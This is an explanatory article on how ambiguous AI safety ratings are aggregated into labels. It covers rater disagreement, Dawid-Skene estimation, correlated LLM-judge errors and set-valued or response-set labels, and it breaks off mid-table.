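# Set-valued labels for ambiguous safety ratings

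## How does a disputed safety rating become a single label?

A safety evaluation of an AI system tests how often the system produces harmful outputs. A developer or an outside researcher collects outputs, such as a chatbot's replies or the actions of an agent (a model that operates software on a user's behalf), and asks raters to judge each one against a written policy. Raters can be people or language models, which are called LLM judges in this role. Raters often disagree about the same output, but most evaluations still store one label per output and base every later calculation on it. A set-valued label instead lists the labels that remain serious candidates for an output, with a stated probability that the list contains the true one.

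### From policy text to gold label

DICES is a dataset of 350 conversations in which users tried to get unsafe replies from a chatbot. Each conversation has safety ratings from 123 people. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the chatbot recommended tea for a cough. Some raters took this for medical advice and marked it unsafe, while others saw nothing wrong with it.

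A made-up but typical pipeline would judge that reply under a policy that forbids "medical advice that could cause harm". The label space, the list of labels that raters may use, is a severity scale from 0 (no violation) to 3 (severe harm), and the team counts 1 or higher as unsafe. Three raters read the reply. The task is a forced choice, so each rater must pick exactly one number even if two seem reasonable. They answer 0, 1 and 1, and the pipeline stores the majority answer, 1. Had they answered 0, 1 and 2, there would be no majority, and the case would go to adjudication, where the raters discuss it or a senior reviewer decides. Either way, the result is a gold label, the single label that everyone who later uses the data treats as correct.

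Labeling pipelines differ mainly in their labels and in how they resolve disagreements. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two people chose among allow, warn, review and refuse for 27,819 cases and agreed on 85.5%. Adjudicators reviewed the 4,032 disagreements and another 932 cases where the two people agreed but a separate model assessment differed. Other pipelines rely almost entirely on models. *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) used three LLM judges on 32,000 items, sent the 20.1% with the most serious disagreements to an AI-assisted adjudicator, and settled smaller differences by majority or median. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) took its three votes from prompt variants of a single LLM judge, yet 611,710 labels, 24.9% of the total, needed adjudication.

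Adjudication always produces a label, but people may disagree with it. The final labels in *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration* matched an adjudicated human consensus 76.5% of the time on whether a response had advanced a harmful goal, but only 40.4% of the time on a safety score from 0 to 4. In *System Prompts*, one human rater matched the final automated label on 72 of 105 responses. One rater is weak evidence about people in general, but this is enough to show that single labels can conceal considerable disagreement.

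Gold labels are best known for their use in calculating the unsafe rate, the share of a model's outputs labeled unsafe. Evaluators also use them to validate LLM judges. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure. Evaluators collect several human ratings per item, reduce them to one, and count how often the judge agrees with the result. A judge that passes may then filter content or estimate unsafe rates on its own. Developers also train safety classifiers on gold labels. A company that sets a maximum unsafe rate for release is therefore relying indirectly on thousands of decisions like the one about tea, where the two-to-one vote is no longer visible.

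The choice of voting rule can change a conclusion. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) tested a patch meant to restore safe behaviour in models after further training, and scored responses by the majority vote of three LLM judges. When one judge scored the same responses, the patch's measured effect on safety changed sign for some of the smaller models.

Chance also plays a part, and for contested outputs it plays a large one. Suppose that 60% of all the people who might serve as raters would call a certain reply unsafe. The probability that at least two of three randomly chosen raters call it unsafe is

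0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648,

so about one panel in three would record "safe". Two separate panels would contradict each other 46% of the time. If 90% of possible raters would call the reply unsafe, that figure falls to about 5%. The stored label looks the same in both cases.

### Why raters disagree

Disagreement has at least four sources, and they call for different remedies.

Some disagreement among raters is error. The instructions for DICES asked raters to judge only the chatbot's reply, but Oesterling and colleagues found that some raters marked conversations unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even where the chatbot responded well. Those raters misread the task, and others make similar mistakes through inattention. Better training or a second look should remove most of these errors.

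Careful raters can read an ambiguous item in two ways. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) defines a task as ambiguous when it gives too little information to identify a unique interpretation. Its example is whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may hear an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch rater may hear a slur from the Second World War. Images can be ambiguous too. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) collected comments from 637 raters of AI-generated pictures. Several people took red paint in one picture for blood, or expected others to. More context, such as who William is or what the red substance is, would often settle such cases.

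Guerdan and colleagues call a task vague when it doesn't indicate where to draw the line. Everyone may still understand the output. The tea reply is probably an example, because "medical advice" has no sharp boundary. A clearer example comes from DICES, where the chatbot sometimes changed the subject when a user said something objectionable, instead of refusing or objecting. The experts who supplied the dataset's gold labels counted this as safe. Some raters thought that letting the remark pass was itself harmful, and the policy didn't specify whether deflection was enough. The remedy is to rewrite the policy, as Oesterling and colleagues recommend, though they use "policy ambiguity" for both ambiguous wording and unclear boundaries. Distinguishing the two is useful because more context about the conversation wouldn't resolve the deflection problem.

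Raters who understand both the output and the rule can still disagree about what counts as harm because their values differ. In one DICES conversation, a user believed the Earth was flat, and the chatbot replied with kind words about the wonders of nature and a question about Mount Everest. Raters could disagree about that reply depending on whether they care more about correcting falsehoods or about courtesy. Such differences in values sometimes correlate with age, education or other group characteristics. Training will not remove them, and a clearer policy settles the disagreement only by deciding whose view prevails.

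In practice the categories overlap. As Oesterling and colleagues point out, clarifying a policy often requires a choice about values, so wording that seems merely loose may be hiding a disagreement. But the distinction matters for the gold label. It is sensible to outvote a rater who misread the instructions, but when the majority outvotes a Dutch rater who correctly recognised a slur, the label loses accurate information about the item. Majority vote treats both cases the same way because it only counts the ratings.

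### How common disagreement is

Studies from 2026 fairly consistently find frequent disagreement over safety ratings, although they measure it in different ways and several deliberately chose hard cases.

In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a safety benchmark in 13 language settings from the text of AI regulations and policy documents. Five LLM judges compared each query or response with a specific rule and labeled it safe, unsafe or ambiguous. The team kept an item only if at least four of the five agreed on safe or on unsafe, and discarded the rest. They then selected 20 items of each of four types in each language, 1,040 in all, and had 10 people rate each item. Individual human ratings matched the dataset label 81.6% of the time overall, 88.1% for simple queries and 72.6% for responses.

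More than a quarter of human ratings went against the label on responses that were clear according to the models. The sample isn't typical of what chatbots produce, since Zhao and colleagues wrote the responses to lie close to the boundary of a rule. The figure also doesn't distinguish disagreement among people from an error shared by the models. A majority vote among the 10 raters helps a little with this. It matched the dataset label for 82.7% of responses, so some of the individual disagreement cancels out. For the other 17.3%, about 45 of the 260 responses, the raters either favored the opposite label or split five to five.

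Models disagree with each other too. Oesterling and colleagues had five LLM judges from the GPT-4o and Qwen families relabel replies about drugs, weapons and banned substances in BeaverTails, a widely used dataset of prompts and replies. Each pair of judges disagreed on 10% to 20% of the items. From this, they infer that a new round of human labelling could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels in the dataset. That is a rough guess, because it assumes that one category of harm is representative of the others and relies on earlier findings that people disagree more than models do. The dataset also came without detailed guidelines, so some of the disagreement must come from each model having to fill in much of the policy itself. These models are fairly old, and newer ones might agree more.

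The most careful record-keeping is in *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether an agent noticed a risk, what type of action it took, and whether the action was safe. Three people rated each of 243 items on one of those questions to check the benchmark's LLM judges. All three agreed on 165 items, two agreed on 67, and all three chose different labels on 11. The sample deliberately included outputs on which the LLM judges had split, so the raters probably disagreed more often than they would in ordinary use.

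Whether raters can tie depends on how many labels they have to choose from. On whether an action was safe, raters were unanimous for 70 of 84 items and never tied, because three people choosing between two labels always produce a majority, even when they disagree. On how far the agent had recognised the risk, which had four levels, they were unanimous for only 41 of 82 items and tied on 7.

Reviewers then assigned a final label to each unresolved item. Shang and colleagues stored these labels separately and left the individual ratings unchanged, so later readers can still find the split votes. They also dropped eight further items from the original sample of 251, four because the scenario was too ambiguous to contain a clear request and four because more than one label was defensible. Dropping such items is common and makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but the benchmark then no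 longer tests models on cases where the right answer is unclear. Guerdan and colleagues argue that removing every ambiguous item isn't workable for safety, where many people regard the whole task as subjective.

Disagreement can also be rare. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three security experts whether the written policy and the evidence permitted an agent's intended operation, such as paying a refund, in each of 200 cases. The experts were unanimous on 186. Discussion of the other 14 changed the majority label in 3, which suggests that a two-to-one vote is unreliable even when specialists answer a precise question.

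Jing and colleagues then translated the policies into formal rules and ran them through two separately written programs. Both programs reproduced the experts' verdict in 198 of the 200 cases and left the same two unresolved. In one of these, an approval for marketing use was still active after someone had withdrawn a separate approval for an audit. The evidence didn't restate who had issued the marketing approval, so a reader could infer it from context but a strict reading left it open. The experts' label was "allow", and Jing and colleagues recorded both that label and the alternative reading. Their conclusions held when they repeated the analysis without the two cases. Handling doubtful cases by hand is easy when there are only 2, but it would be much harder for the 611,710 adjudicated labels in *System Prompts*.

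### A set in place of a single label

Some pipelines already have a label for disputed ratings. The Chinese safety benchmark in *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) labels items safe, unsafe or disputed. When its LLM judges split two to one, another model reviews the case, and human experts inspect 40% of those cases and can overrule the models. A "disputed" label is an honest way to record doubt, and with only two other labels, the dispute is clearly between safe and unsafe. On a four-point scale it would be less informative, since a dispute between 0 and 1 means something very different from a dispute between 0 and 3. The labels also come without an error rate, so a user of the data can't tell how often an item marked "safe" should have been marked otherwise.

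The proposal is to record a label set instead, containing all the labels that are still candidates for the output. The procedure for choosing the labels produces sets that contain the true label with a probability fixed in advance, called the coverage. If the three raters were LLM judges, the record for the reply about tea might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | Chatbot reply recommending tea for a cough |
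| Label space | Severity 0, 1, 2 or 3 |
| Ratings received | 0, 1, 1 |
| Label set | {0, 1} |
| Target coverage | 90% |
| Reference label | The majority label that a panel of five trained people would give under the same policy |

The set rules out serious harm but leaves open whether the reply breaks the policy at all. It comes from a procedure whose sets should contain the reference label at least 90% of the time across many outputs. That rate is an average, not the chance that this particular set is right. The set is also different from a list of the labels the raters gave, and from a response set, in which a single rater ticks every label that seems reasonable. A response set has no such guarantee.

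The 90% means little without the last row of the table. Suppose 60% of raters would give another reply a 1 and the rest would give it a 0. A large panel would nearly always return a 1, so the set {1} would very likely contain the panel's label. But it would miss a randomly chosen rater's answer 40% of the time.

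## What is the true label if nobody can observe it?

For disputed safety ratings, the only record of the truth is somebody's judgement. Coverage therefore has no definite meaning until an evaluator chooses which label will count as true, called the reference label.

In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) discuss photographs of skin conditions. The datasets contain dermatologists' opinions because finding out what a patient really has may take invasive and expensive tests. A guarantee can refer to the label that wins a vote among the dermatologists, or to a label drawn at random from their combined opinions (aggregated coverage). Stutz and colleagues call a guarantee for the true distribution of labels "an impossible task", because nobody observes labels drawn from it. The problem is often worse for safety ratings, because a biopsy could settle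 many skin cases, but it's hard to say what test would settle whether a chatbot's joke was demeaning.

### Five definitions applied to one reply

Suppose 100 people rate a chatbot's reply, and 60 answer "safe" and 40 "unsafe". The pipeline could record {safe}, {unsafe} or {safe, unsafe}. The reference label could be defined in at least five ways, and which of these sets cover the reply depends on the definition.

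The reference label could be the one that follows from applying the written policy correctly, and the votes would only be evidence of what it is. If the policy clearly forbids the reply, the reference label is "unsafe", and {safe} is wrong even though 60 people chose "safe". An unclear policy may not produce a single answer, so Guerdan and colleagues define a valid response set, which contains every answer that is correct under at least one reasonable reading of the instructions. If both answers are valid, the evaluator must also decide whether a label set has to contain at least one valid answer, in which case all three pass, or every valid answer, in which case only {safe, unsafe} passes.

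A latent class is a hidden category that explains the ratings. The analyst assumes that the reply really is safe or unsafe and that raters sometimes misjudge it, so the majority can be wrong. Suppose raters recognise 55% of unsafe replies and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. An unsafe reply should get about 55 "unsafe" votes out of 100, and a safe one about 10. The observed count of 40 is much closer to 55, so the latent class is very probably "unsafe". If raters instead misjudge 30% of both safe and unsafe replies, the expected counts are 70 for an unsafe reply and 30 for a safe one, and a count of 40 makes "safe" more likely.

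The majority label of a named population is simpler. The reference label is "safe" if the 100 raters are the whole population, and probably "safe" if they are a sample, since an evenly divided population would produce 60 or more "safe" votes only about 3% of the time. A smaller panel would be less reliable. In a large population with the same 60–40 split, most of five randomly chosen people would vote "safe" only 68% of the time.

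The evaluator could also use the answer of one randomly drawn member of the population as the true label. The set {safe} then covers the true label with probability 60%, and more data about the reply will not raise that probability.

Finally, she could treat the whole label distribution, 60% safe and 40% unsafe, as the truth. A set of labels can't contain a distribution, because it lists answers without their proportions. The set {safe, unsafe} would be the same if the split were 95 to 5.

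| Reference label | {safe} | {unsafe} | {safe, unsafe} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy that clearly forbids the reply | Misses | Covers | Covers |
| Policy with two valid answers, both required | Misses | Misses | Covers |
| Latent class, raters overlook many unsafe replies | Very probably misses | Very probably covers | Covers |
| Latent class, raters err 30% of the time both ways | Very probably covers | Very probably misses | Covers |
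| Majority of the 100 raters | Covers | Misses | Covers |
| Majority of five random raters | 68% | 32% | 100% |
| One random rater | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Whole label distribution | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |

The set {safe, unsafe} does well in the table only because it contains every possible label. A pipeline that assigned this set to every reply would have perfect coverage, but its labels wouldn't distinguish safe replies from unsafe ones.

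These definitions can give different labels in real data. *A Case for Moving Beyond “Gold Data” in AI Safety Evaluation* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) compares the crowd's majority vote with the experts' gold label for the 350 conversations in DICES. The two differed in 119 conversations, or 34%. The crowd's majority was "safe" and the gold label "unsafe" in 30% of conversations, and the reverse was true in 4%. In one conversation, a user asked a demeaning question about Asian people's build, and the chatbot replied that it might not be the best one to ask and asked why the user wanted to know. Of 104 crowd raters, 70 considered this safe, while the experts marked it unsafe because of bias. If each set contained only the crowd's majority label, coverage would be 100% measured against the crowd's majority vote and 66% measured against the experts' gold label.

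### How the Dawid-Skene model estimates a hidden label

The latent class is the only one of the five that needs a statistical model to define it. The standard model comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate the error rates of people who fill in patient records, even when the patient's true response is unavailable.

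In their model, every item has one hidden label Y, and a share π_k of all items has label k. Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table of how probable each answer is for each true label. A fairly good safety rater might have this one:

| True label | Rater answers "safe" | Rater answers "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Unsafe | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The last part is an assumption that raters' answers are independent given the true label. Once we know that a reply is unsafe, learning that one rater missed it tells us nothing about whether another did. The probability of seeing answers x₁ to x_M from M raters is then

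P(x₁, …, x_M) = Σ_k π_k × P(x₁ | Y = k) × … × P(x_M | Y = k).

In *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019) call the independence assumption debatable but say the model has proved very useful in practice.

If the analyst knew the true labels, she could fill in the matrices by counting. If she knew the matrices, she could work out which labels were probable. She knows neither, so she alternates between the two:

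1. Make a first guess at each item's label probabilities, for example the share of votes for each label.
2. Re-estimate the class shares and every rater's matrix by counting answers, weighting each item by its current label probabilities.
3. Recalculate each item's label probabilities from the new matrices with Bayes' rule.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose three raters currently have the matrix above, 10% of all replies are unsafe, and two of the raters answer "unsafe" while the third answers "safe". The odds that the reply is unsafe are

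(0.1 / 0.9) × (0.8 / 0.1) × (0.8 / 0.1) × (0.2 / 0.9) ≈ 1.58,

which is a probability of 61%. At the next count, this reply enters as 0.61 of an unsafe reply and 0.39 of a safe one. The rater who answered "safe" gets 0.61 of a miss, and the other two get 0.39 of a false alarm each. Over thousands of replies, these fractions add up to an error profile for each rater.

The profiles can make the model much more accurate than a majority vote. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives an example in which most raters are spammers. Majority voting never converges on the right answers there, while the Dawid-Skene estimates converge very quickly because the model learns to ignore the spammers.

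The same arithmetic can make either label nearly certain for the reply with 60 "safe" and 40 "unsafe" votes, a split most people would call contested. With equal prior odds, if raters recognise 55% of unsafe replies and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones, the odds are about 360 billion to one that the reply is unsafe. If they instead mislabel 30% of replies in each class, the odds are about 23 million to one that it is safe. The odds are this extreme because the formula treats the 100 votes as 100 independent pieces of evidence.

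### When the ratings are enough to recover the truth

The model needs at least three raters because two don't provide enough data to determine its unknowns. With two labels, two raters can produce four combinations of answers. The frequencies of those combinations sum to one, so only three are independent. The model has five unknowns: the share of unsafe items and two error rates for each rater. Many different values of the unknowns therefore fit the data equally well. With three raters, there are seven independent frequencies and seven unknowns.

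Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) prove in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* that a unique solution exists in almost every case, although matching counts alone do not guarantee one. The exceptions include cases where raters' answers are unrelated to the true label. The theorem also implies that three raters are enough for a four-point severity scale if all three use the whole scale. These results assume unlimited data and a known number of classes.

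Even then, the solution is unique only up to relabelling. If we swap the names "safe" and "unsafe" and reverse every rater's error rates to match, the model predicts the same ratings. We can therefore use the ratings to separate the replies into two classes, but we need an outside assumption to identify the unsafe class, usually that raters are better than chance. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, use a fairly weak version. They divide the raters into three groups and assume that, on average within each group, the correct label is more probable than any particular wrong one. Individual raters may still be bad. But if most people misjudge a whole category of harm, the assumption fails for that category, and we can't detect the failure from the ratings.

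Zhang and colleagues note that the alternating updates can stop at a solution that is best only among nearby ones, so the starting guess matters. Rare classes are another problem, and unsafe outputs are often rare. *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (He, 2026) reports simulations with STAPLE, a version of the Dawid-Skene model that combines several experts' outlines of an organ or tumour. When the target filled 5% of the image, STAPLE's overlap with the known truth was 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.84 for majority voting. At 0.5%, the scores were 0.05 and 0.56. With so few target points, the model has little data on how well raters recognise them. If it wrongly labels some of them as background, it has even less data at the next update and mislabels more. The simulations used image outlines, but the equations are the same for safety ratings, so a team whose model produces one unsafe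 reply in 200 should probably check the result against a plain vote.

### What correlated errors do to the estimate

Independence given the true label is the condition that LLM judges are most likely to violate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that these judges share pretraining data, model families and post-training methods.

In the earlier example, three raters' answers gave a 61% probability of "unsafe". If the two who answered "unsafe" are near-copies of one model and always answer alike, their agreement contributes one factor of 8 instead of two. The odds then fall from 1.58 to 0.20 and the probability to 16%, so "safe" becomes the more probable label. This calculation still assumes that we know each rater's error rates. In practice the statistical model estimates them from agreement, so two raters who repeat each other's mistakes tend to look accurate and gain influence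 over the result.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, construct a more extreme case. For one pattern of votes from three dependent judges, the correct probability of the positive label is 3.8%, but a calculation that assumes independence gives 96.8%, even with the right error rates for each judge. The example is artificial, and two of its judges are wrong more often than right. But they also prove that even when every judge is better than chance, assuming independence can cause an error rate that adding more judges doesn't remove, because the whole panel sometimes errs together.

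Real judges show a similar pattern. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine LLMs from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On the main dataset, their majority vote was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The Dawid-Skene model and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of such gaps. The judges, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now well behind the best models, and newer ones may make fewer of the same mistakes.

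Kohli treated the majority label of 100 human raters per item as the correct answer, so a judge that agreed with a sensible minority was counted as wrong. Balasubramanian and colleagues similarly counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its human raters had marked it so. Their best model of dependence was 79% accurate by that standard, compared with 69% for a simple vote. Both studies test methods for finding a hidden truth by comparing the results with a population's majority view. That is a reasonable way to measure agreement with people, but it can't show that the hidden class is anything more than what most people would say.

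The hidden classes may not exist. Harm often comes in degrees, and the labels "safe" and "unsafe" divide a continuous scale in two. *AGORA* (2026) examines this case for quality ratings. When quality is continuous, Dawid-Skene estimation finds the set of classes that comes closest to reproducing the ratings. It still outputs a probability for each class, but that probability describes the approximation, not a fact about the item.

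### Is disagreement noise or information?

Dawid and Skene's model treats every departure from the hidden label as an error. The best reason to think this way about safety is that some raters really are wrong, and identifying their errors requires a standard outside the ratings. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) focuses mostly on questions with several valid answers, but it accepts that some disagreement is error. A policy also needs a standard because a user whose account is suspended can fairly ask which rule she broke, and telling her that 60 of 100 people disliked what she did doesn't answer her.

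The opposing view is perspectivism, which treats disagreement as information that a dataset should keep. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) distinguishes a weak form, which preserves each rater's labels, from a strong form, which also uses the disagreement in training and evaluating models. The case for perspectivism is strongest for words like "offensive" and "demeaning", because people's reactions are a large part of what these words mean. If 40% of people feel insulted by a reply, it has insulted many people, even if the majority disagrees. An expert's gold label has the same problem, since it also comes from particular people. In DICES, the experts were industry staff who write the guidelines for raters.

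Perspectivists also argue, as *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) does, that disagreements are often systematic. This supports their view less than it seems to, because a systematic pattern rules out random slips but could still come from a shared misunderstanding. The DICES raters who penalised the user's words instead of the chatbot's reply misread the task, though they may have done so consistently.

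It is more useful to ask what would change a rater's mind. If she withdraws her answer after rereading the rule or learning a fact, the disagreement was noise. If she understands the rule and the facts and still keeps her answer, we need some authority other than the facts to call it an error. A team can accept perspectivism and still drop some ratings. *Structured Disagreement* separates a rater's reliability (her consistency) from her point of view, so a team can drop raters who answer at random without first deciding who is right.

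*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) says the boundary between tasks with and without a single truth is poorly defined, and notes that people disagree even about parts of speech and medical diagnoses. So a split vote can't show whether a task has a single truth. Whether a contested safety item has a single true label depends mainly on the question the raters had to answer.

### Choosing a reference label for the question

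For a policy violation, the natural choice of true label is the correct application of the policy. In practice, this means the ruling of a named panel trained on the policy, with written reasons that others can check. A crowd is a poor substitute for the panel. Wang and colleagues found that crowd raters and experts cited policy-specific guidelines about equally often, but for different conversations. The correlation between their answers was 0.39, compared with 0.66 for harmful content. Where the policy supports two answers, the panel should record both as valid until someone amends the policy. The resulting guarantee applies to the panel's rulings, which can still misapply the policy.

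For offensiveness, the judgment of one random member of a named population is usually a better reference than the majority's. A majority label leaves out a 40% minority completely, while a random draw gives it 40% of the weight. The whole distribution preserves even more information, if the pipeline can store it. Choosing the population is a value judgment that no calculation can settle. For the question about Asian people's build, a sample of all users and a sample of Asian users could give quite different distributions.

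Whether a factual hazard exists, such as a toxic dose or exploitable code, does not depend on how raters vote. The best reference label is a test result, even if the team can test only a small sample of items. Without a test, a latent class model is sensible, provided the raters know the subject and answered independently. A lay majority is the worst choice here, because its label will be wrong whenever most raters share a false belief.

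The instructions to raters should match the choice. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) restates a distinction between prescriptive annotation, in which raters apply a given rule, and descriptive annotation, in which they report their own views. Many safety tasks mix the two under one label. When raters disagreed about the chatbot that recommended tea for a cough, some may have been judging whether tea is harmful and others whether the reply counted as medical advice. Asking these as separate questions would give each its own reference label and probably remove some of the disagreement.

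## What changes when raters may mark every label they find reasonable?

When a rater finds two labels defensible but a forced-choice task lets her pick only one, her answer looks the same as that of a rater who is certain. A response set preserves the difference because it can contain both labels. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025; the final version of their paper on validating judges without gold labels) examines what forced choice leaves out and how much this can harm the selection of an LLM judge.

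### Two replies with the same votes

Suppose a large group of people judges two chatbot replies. On reply A, half of them accept only "safe" and the other half accept only "unsafe". On reply B, everyone finds both labels reasonable and picks one at random when they have to choose.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only "safe" | 50% | 0% |
| Accept only "unsafe" | 50% | 0% |
| Accept both | 0% | 100% |
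| Choose "unsafe" when forced to pick | 50% | 50% |
| Accept "unsafe", alone or with "safe" | 50% | 100% |

The replies need different remedies. For A, the team may have to decide whose view counts. For B, the raters agree that the policy leaves the answer open, so the team should probably rewrite the policy. The team can't tell from forced choices which problem it has. Using a randomly chosen rater's answer as the reference label doesn't help, because that answer is "unsafe" half the time for both replies.

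Which reply ranks as more dangerous depends on which raters a team counts. Guerdan and colleagues treat an output as positive if the share of raters who accept the harmful label reaches a threshold. By that share, B is more dangerous, since twice as many people accept "unsafe" for B as for A. Counting the people who reject "safe" reverses the order, because that share is 50% for A and 0% for B. The first count suits a filter that should stop anything with a reasonable case against it, such as advice on handling explosives, while the second suits a rule that removes a reply only if many people firmly object to it. A team with response sets can calculate both, but it still has to choose which one to use.

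### Why votes don't reveal response sets

Guerdan and colleagues describe the relation between the two formats with three quantities for each item. The response-set distribution θ gives the share of raters who hold each possible set. The forced-choice distribution O gives the share who pick each label when they may pick only one. The matrix F gives the probability that a rater with a certain set picks a certain label. If people who accept both labels flip a fair coin, F looks like this:

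| | Accepts only "safe" | Accepts only "unsafe" | Accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks "safe" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Picks "unsafe" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The formula is O = Fθ. Suppose 30% of raters accept only "safe", 10% accept only "unsafe" and 60% accept both. Then the share who pick "unsafe" is

0 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4.

The vote is 60 to 40 for "safe", although 70% of raters would accept "unsafe".

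Working backwards from O to θ is generally impossible. In this example, we could replace some of the people who accept both labels with an equal number who accept only one, split evenly between "safe" and "unsafe", without changing the expected vote. A 60–40 vote for "safe" is therefore compatible with anything from 40% to 80% of raters accepting "unsafe". That range assumes we know that people who accept both labels flip a fair coin. If they all give the chatbot the benefit of the doubt and pick "safe", the upper limit rises to 100%.

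Guerdan and colleagues prove in general that, even if raters make no errors, forced choices determine θ only when the task is fully specified, meaning every permitted response set has its own option. Otherwise F has more columns than rows, and at least one column is a mixture of others. Some items are exceptions. If people who accept both labels flip a coin and nobody in a large group picks "unsafe", then practically nobody accepts both. But contested items are rarely that clear. Longer scales make the problem worse. Severity levels 0 to 3 allow 15 non-empty sets, which forced choice reduces to four shares.

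### Adding an option for both

With two labels, adding a third option, "both are reasonable", solves the problem. Raters would then split evenly between "safe" and "unsafe" for reply A, and all of them would choose the new option for reply B. Each response set has one matching answer, so O and θ are the same.

This works only if raters always use the third option when they accept both labels. Some may still pick "safe" because they lean that way, and others may use the third option to say that they don't know. Ordinary "unsure" options often mix raters who understand a reply about drug doses and think the policy supports two verdicts with raters who have never heard of the drug. In the coding that Guerdan and colleagues used for Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments with toxicity ratings, even "no" and "unsure" are a single answer.

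In their simulations, full specification also reduced the number of ratings needed. Judges selected with one rating per item on a fully specified task performed as well as judges selected with three per item on an underspecified one. On a four-level scale, listing every possible set of labels would add 11 options, so checkboxes are more practical. Either way, the ratings are spread over many possible sets. For a dataset with a five-point scale and eight ratings per item, Guerdan and colleagues merged the scale into two labels, because eight ratings are too few to estimate usefully how common each of the 31 possible sets is.

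### What rater error adds

Response sets can also contain mistakes. A rater may miss a reason to call a reply unsafe, or mark a label that she would withdraw on a second reading. Guerdan and colleagues therefore distinguish the set a rater gives from her stable response set, which contains the labels she would consistently endorse if she worked carefully. An error matrix E gives the probability of each observed set for each stable one, and the full model is

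O = F(Eθ\*),

where θ\* is the distribution of stable sets.

Suppose everyone's stable set for reply B contains both labels, but 20% of raters overlook the case for "unsafe" and mark only "safe". The response sets would then show 80% accepting "unsafe", when the true figure is 100%. A forced-choice vote would be further off, at 60 to 40 for "safe" if the other raters split evenly. However, the response sets don't show whether the 20% overlooked "unsafe" or considered and rejected it. Asking the same raters again later might show which, since careless omissions should be less consistent than firm opinions.

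The model assumes that all raters have the same error rates on an item and resolve doubts the same way. Dawid and Skene, by contrast, give each rater a separate error table. The assumption about doubts seems especially questionable for safety, where a cautious rater may pick "unsafe" whenever both labels seem possible and a more permissive one may pick "safe".

In the simulations, rater error affected the ranking of judges less than forced choice did. But Guerdan and colleagues simulated errors only in the human raters, not in the judges, and they call for further work on this point. Rater error had a larger effect on estimates of the share of harmful outputs made directly from human ratings, especially when the errors tended to favor one label.

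### How forced choice can select the wrong judge

A team that needs an LLM judge usually tests several and keeps the one that agrees best with people. Guerdan and colleagues tested this method on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial LLMs. In the worst case, judges selected on forced-choice ratings performed 31% worse than judges selected with response sets. The first version of the paper reported 34%, based on five LLMs and one toxicity dataset.

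An earlier version with eight of the LLMs provides more detail. Guerdan and colleagues used existing datasets in which people had rated properties such as toxicity, the factual consistency of a summary, and whether one sentence follows from another. Most tasks had between 3 and 100 human ratings per item. Only the toxicity task concerned safety. It used Civil Comments, and Guerdan and colleagues chose comments because people had disagreed on them. They gave each LLM a forced-choice prompt and a response-set prompt and sampled it 10 times per item.

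They then selected a judge with each of several measures of agreement:

- Categorical measures compare the most common human label with the judge's most common label. The simplest is the share of items on which the two match, and Cohen's kappa adjusts that share for chance.
- Distributional measures compare the full forced-choice shares, for example 60–40 with 70–30. One of these is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical.
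- The measure they recommend takes the share of people and the share of the judge's runs that accept each label, and averages the squared differences.

Finally, they tested each selected judge on filtering, where it should allow and block the same outputs as people would, and on estimating how many outputs have a property such as toxicity. For both tasks, an output counted as positive if enough raters accepted the positive label.

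Choosing judges by categorical measures led to worse choices even when people rarely accepted a second label. The best distributional measure stayed close to the recommended one until about 20% to 30% of the people who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. The size of the problem varied by task. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the judge with the best Cohen's kappa was also the best at estimation. When the task was to rate the fluency of summaries, choosing by one version of the KL divergence meant using GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which raised the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries by 28 percentage points.

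The damage comes from differences in how people and judges choose when two labels seem reasonable. On the fluency task, the probability that an LLM which had answered "not fluent" would also accept "fluent" ranged from 0.1 to 0.53, depending on the LLM. An example adapted from Guerdan and colleagues shows how this can mislead a team about a single reply:

| | Only "unsafe" | Only "safe" | Both | Choice when both seem reasonable | Picks "unsafe" | Accepts "unsafe" |
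|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
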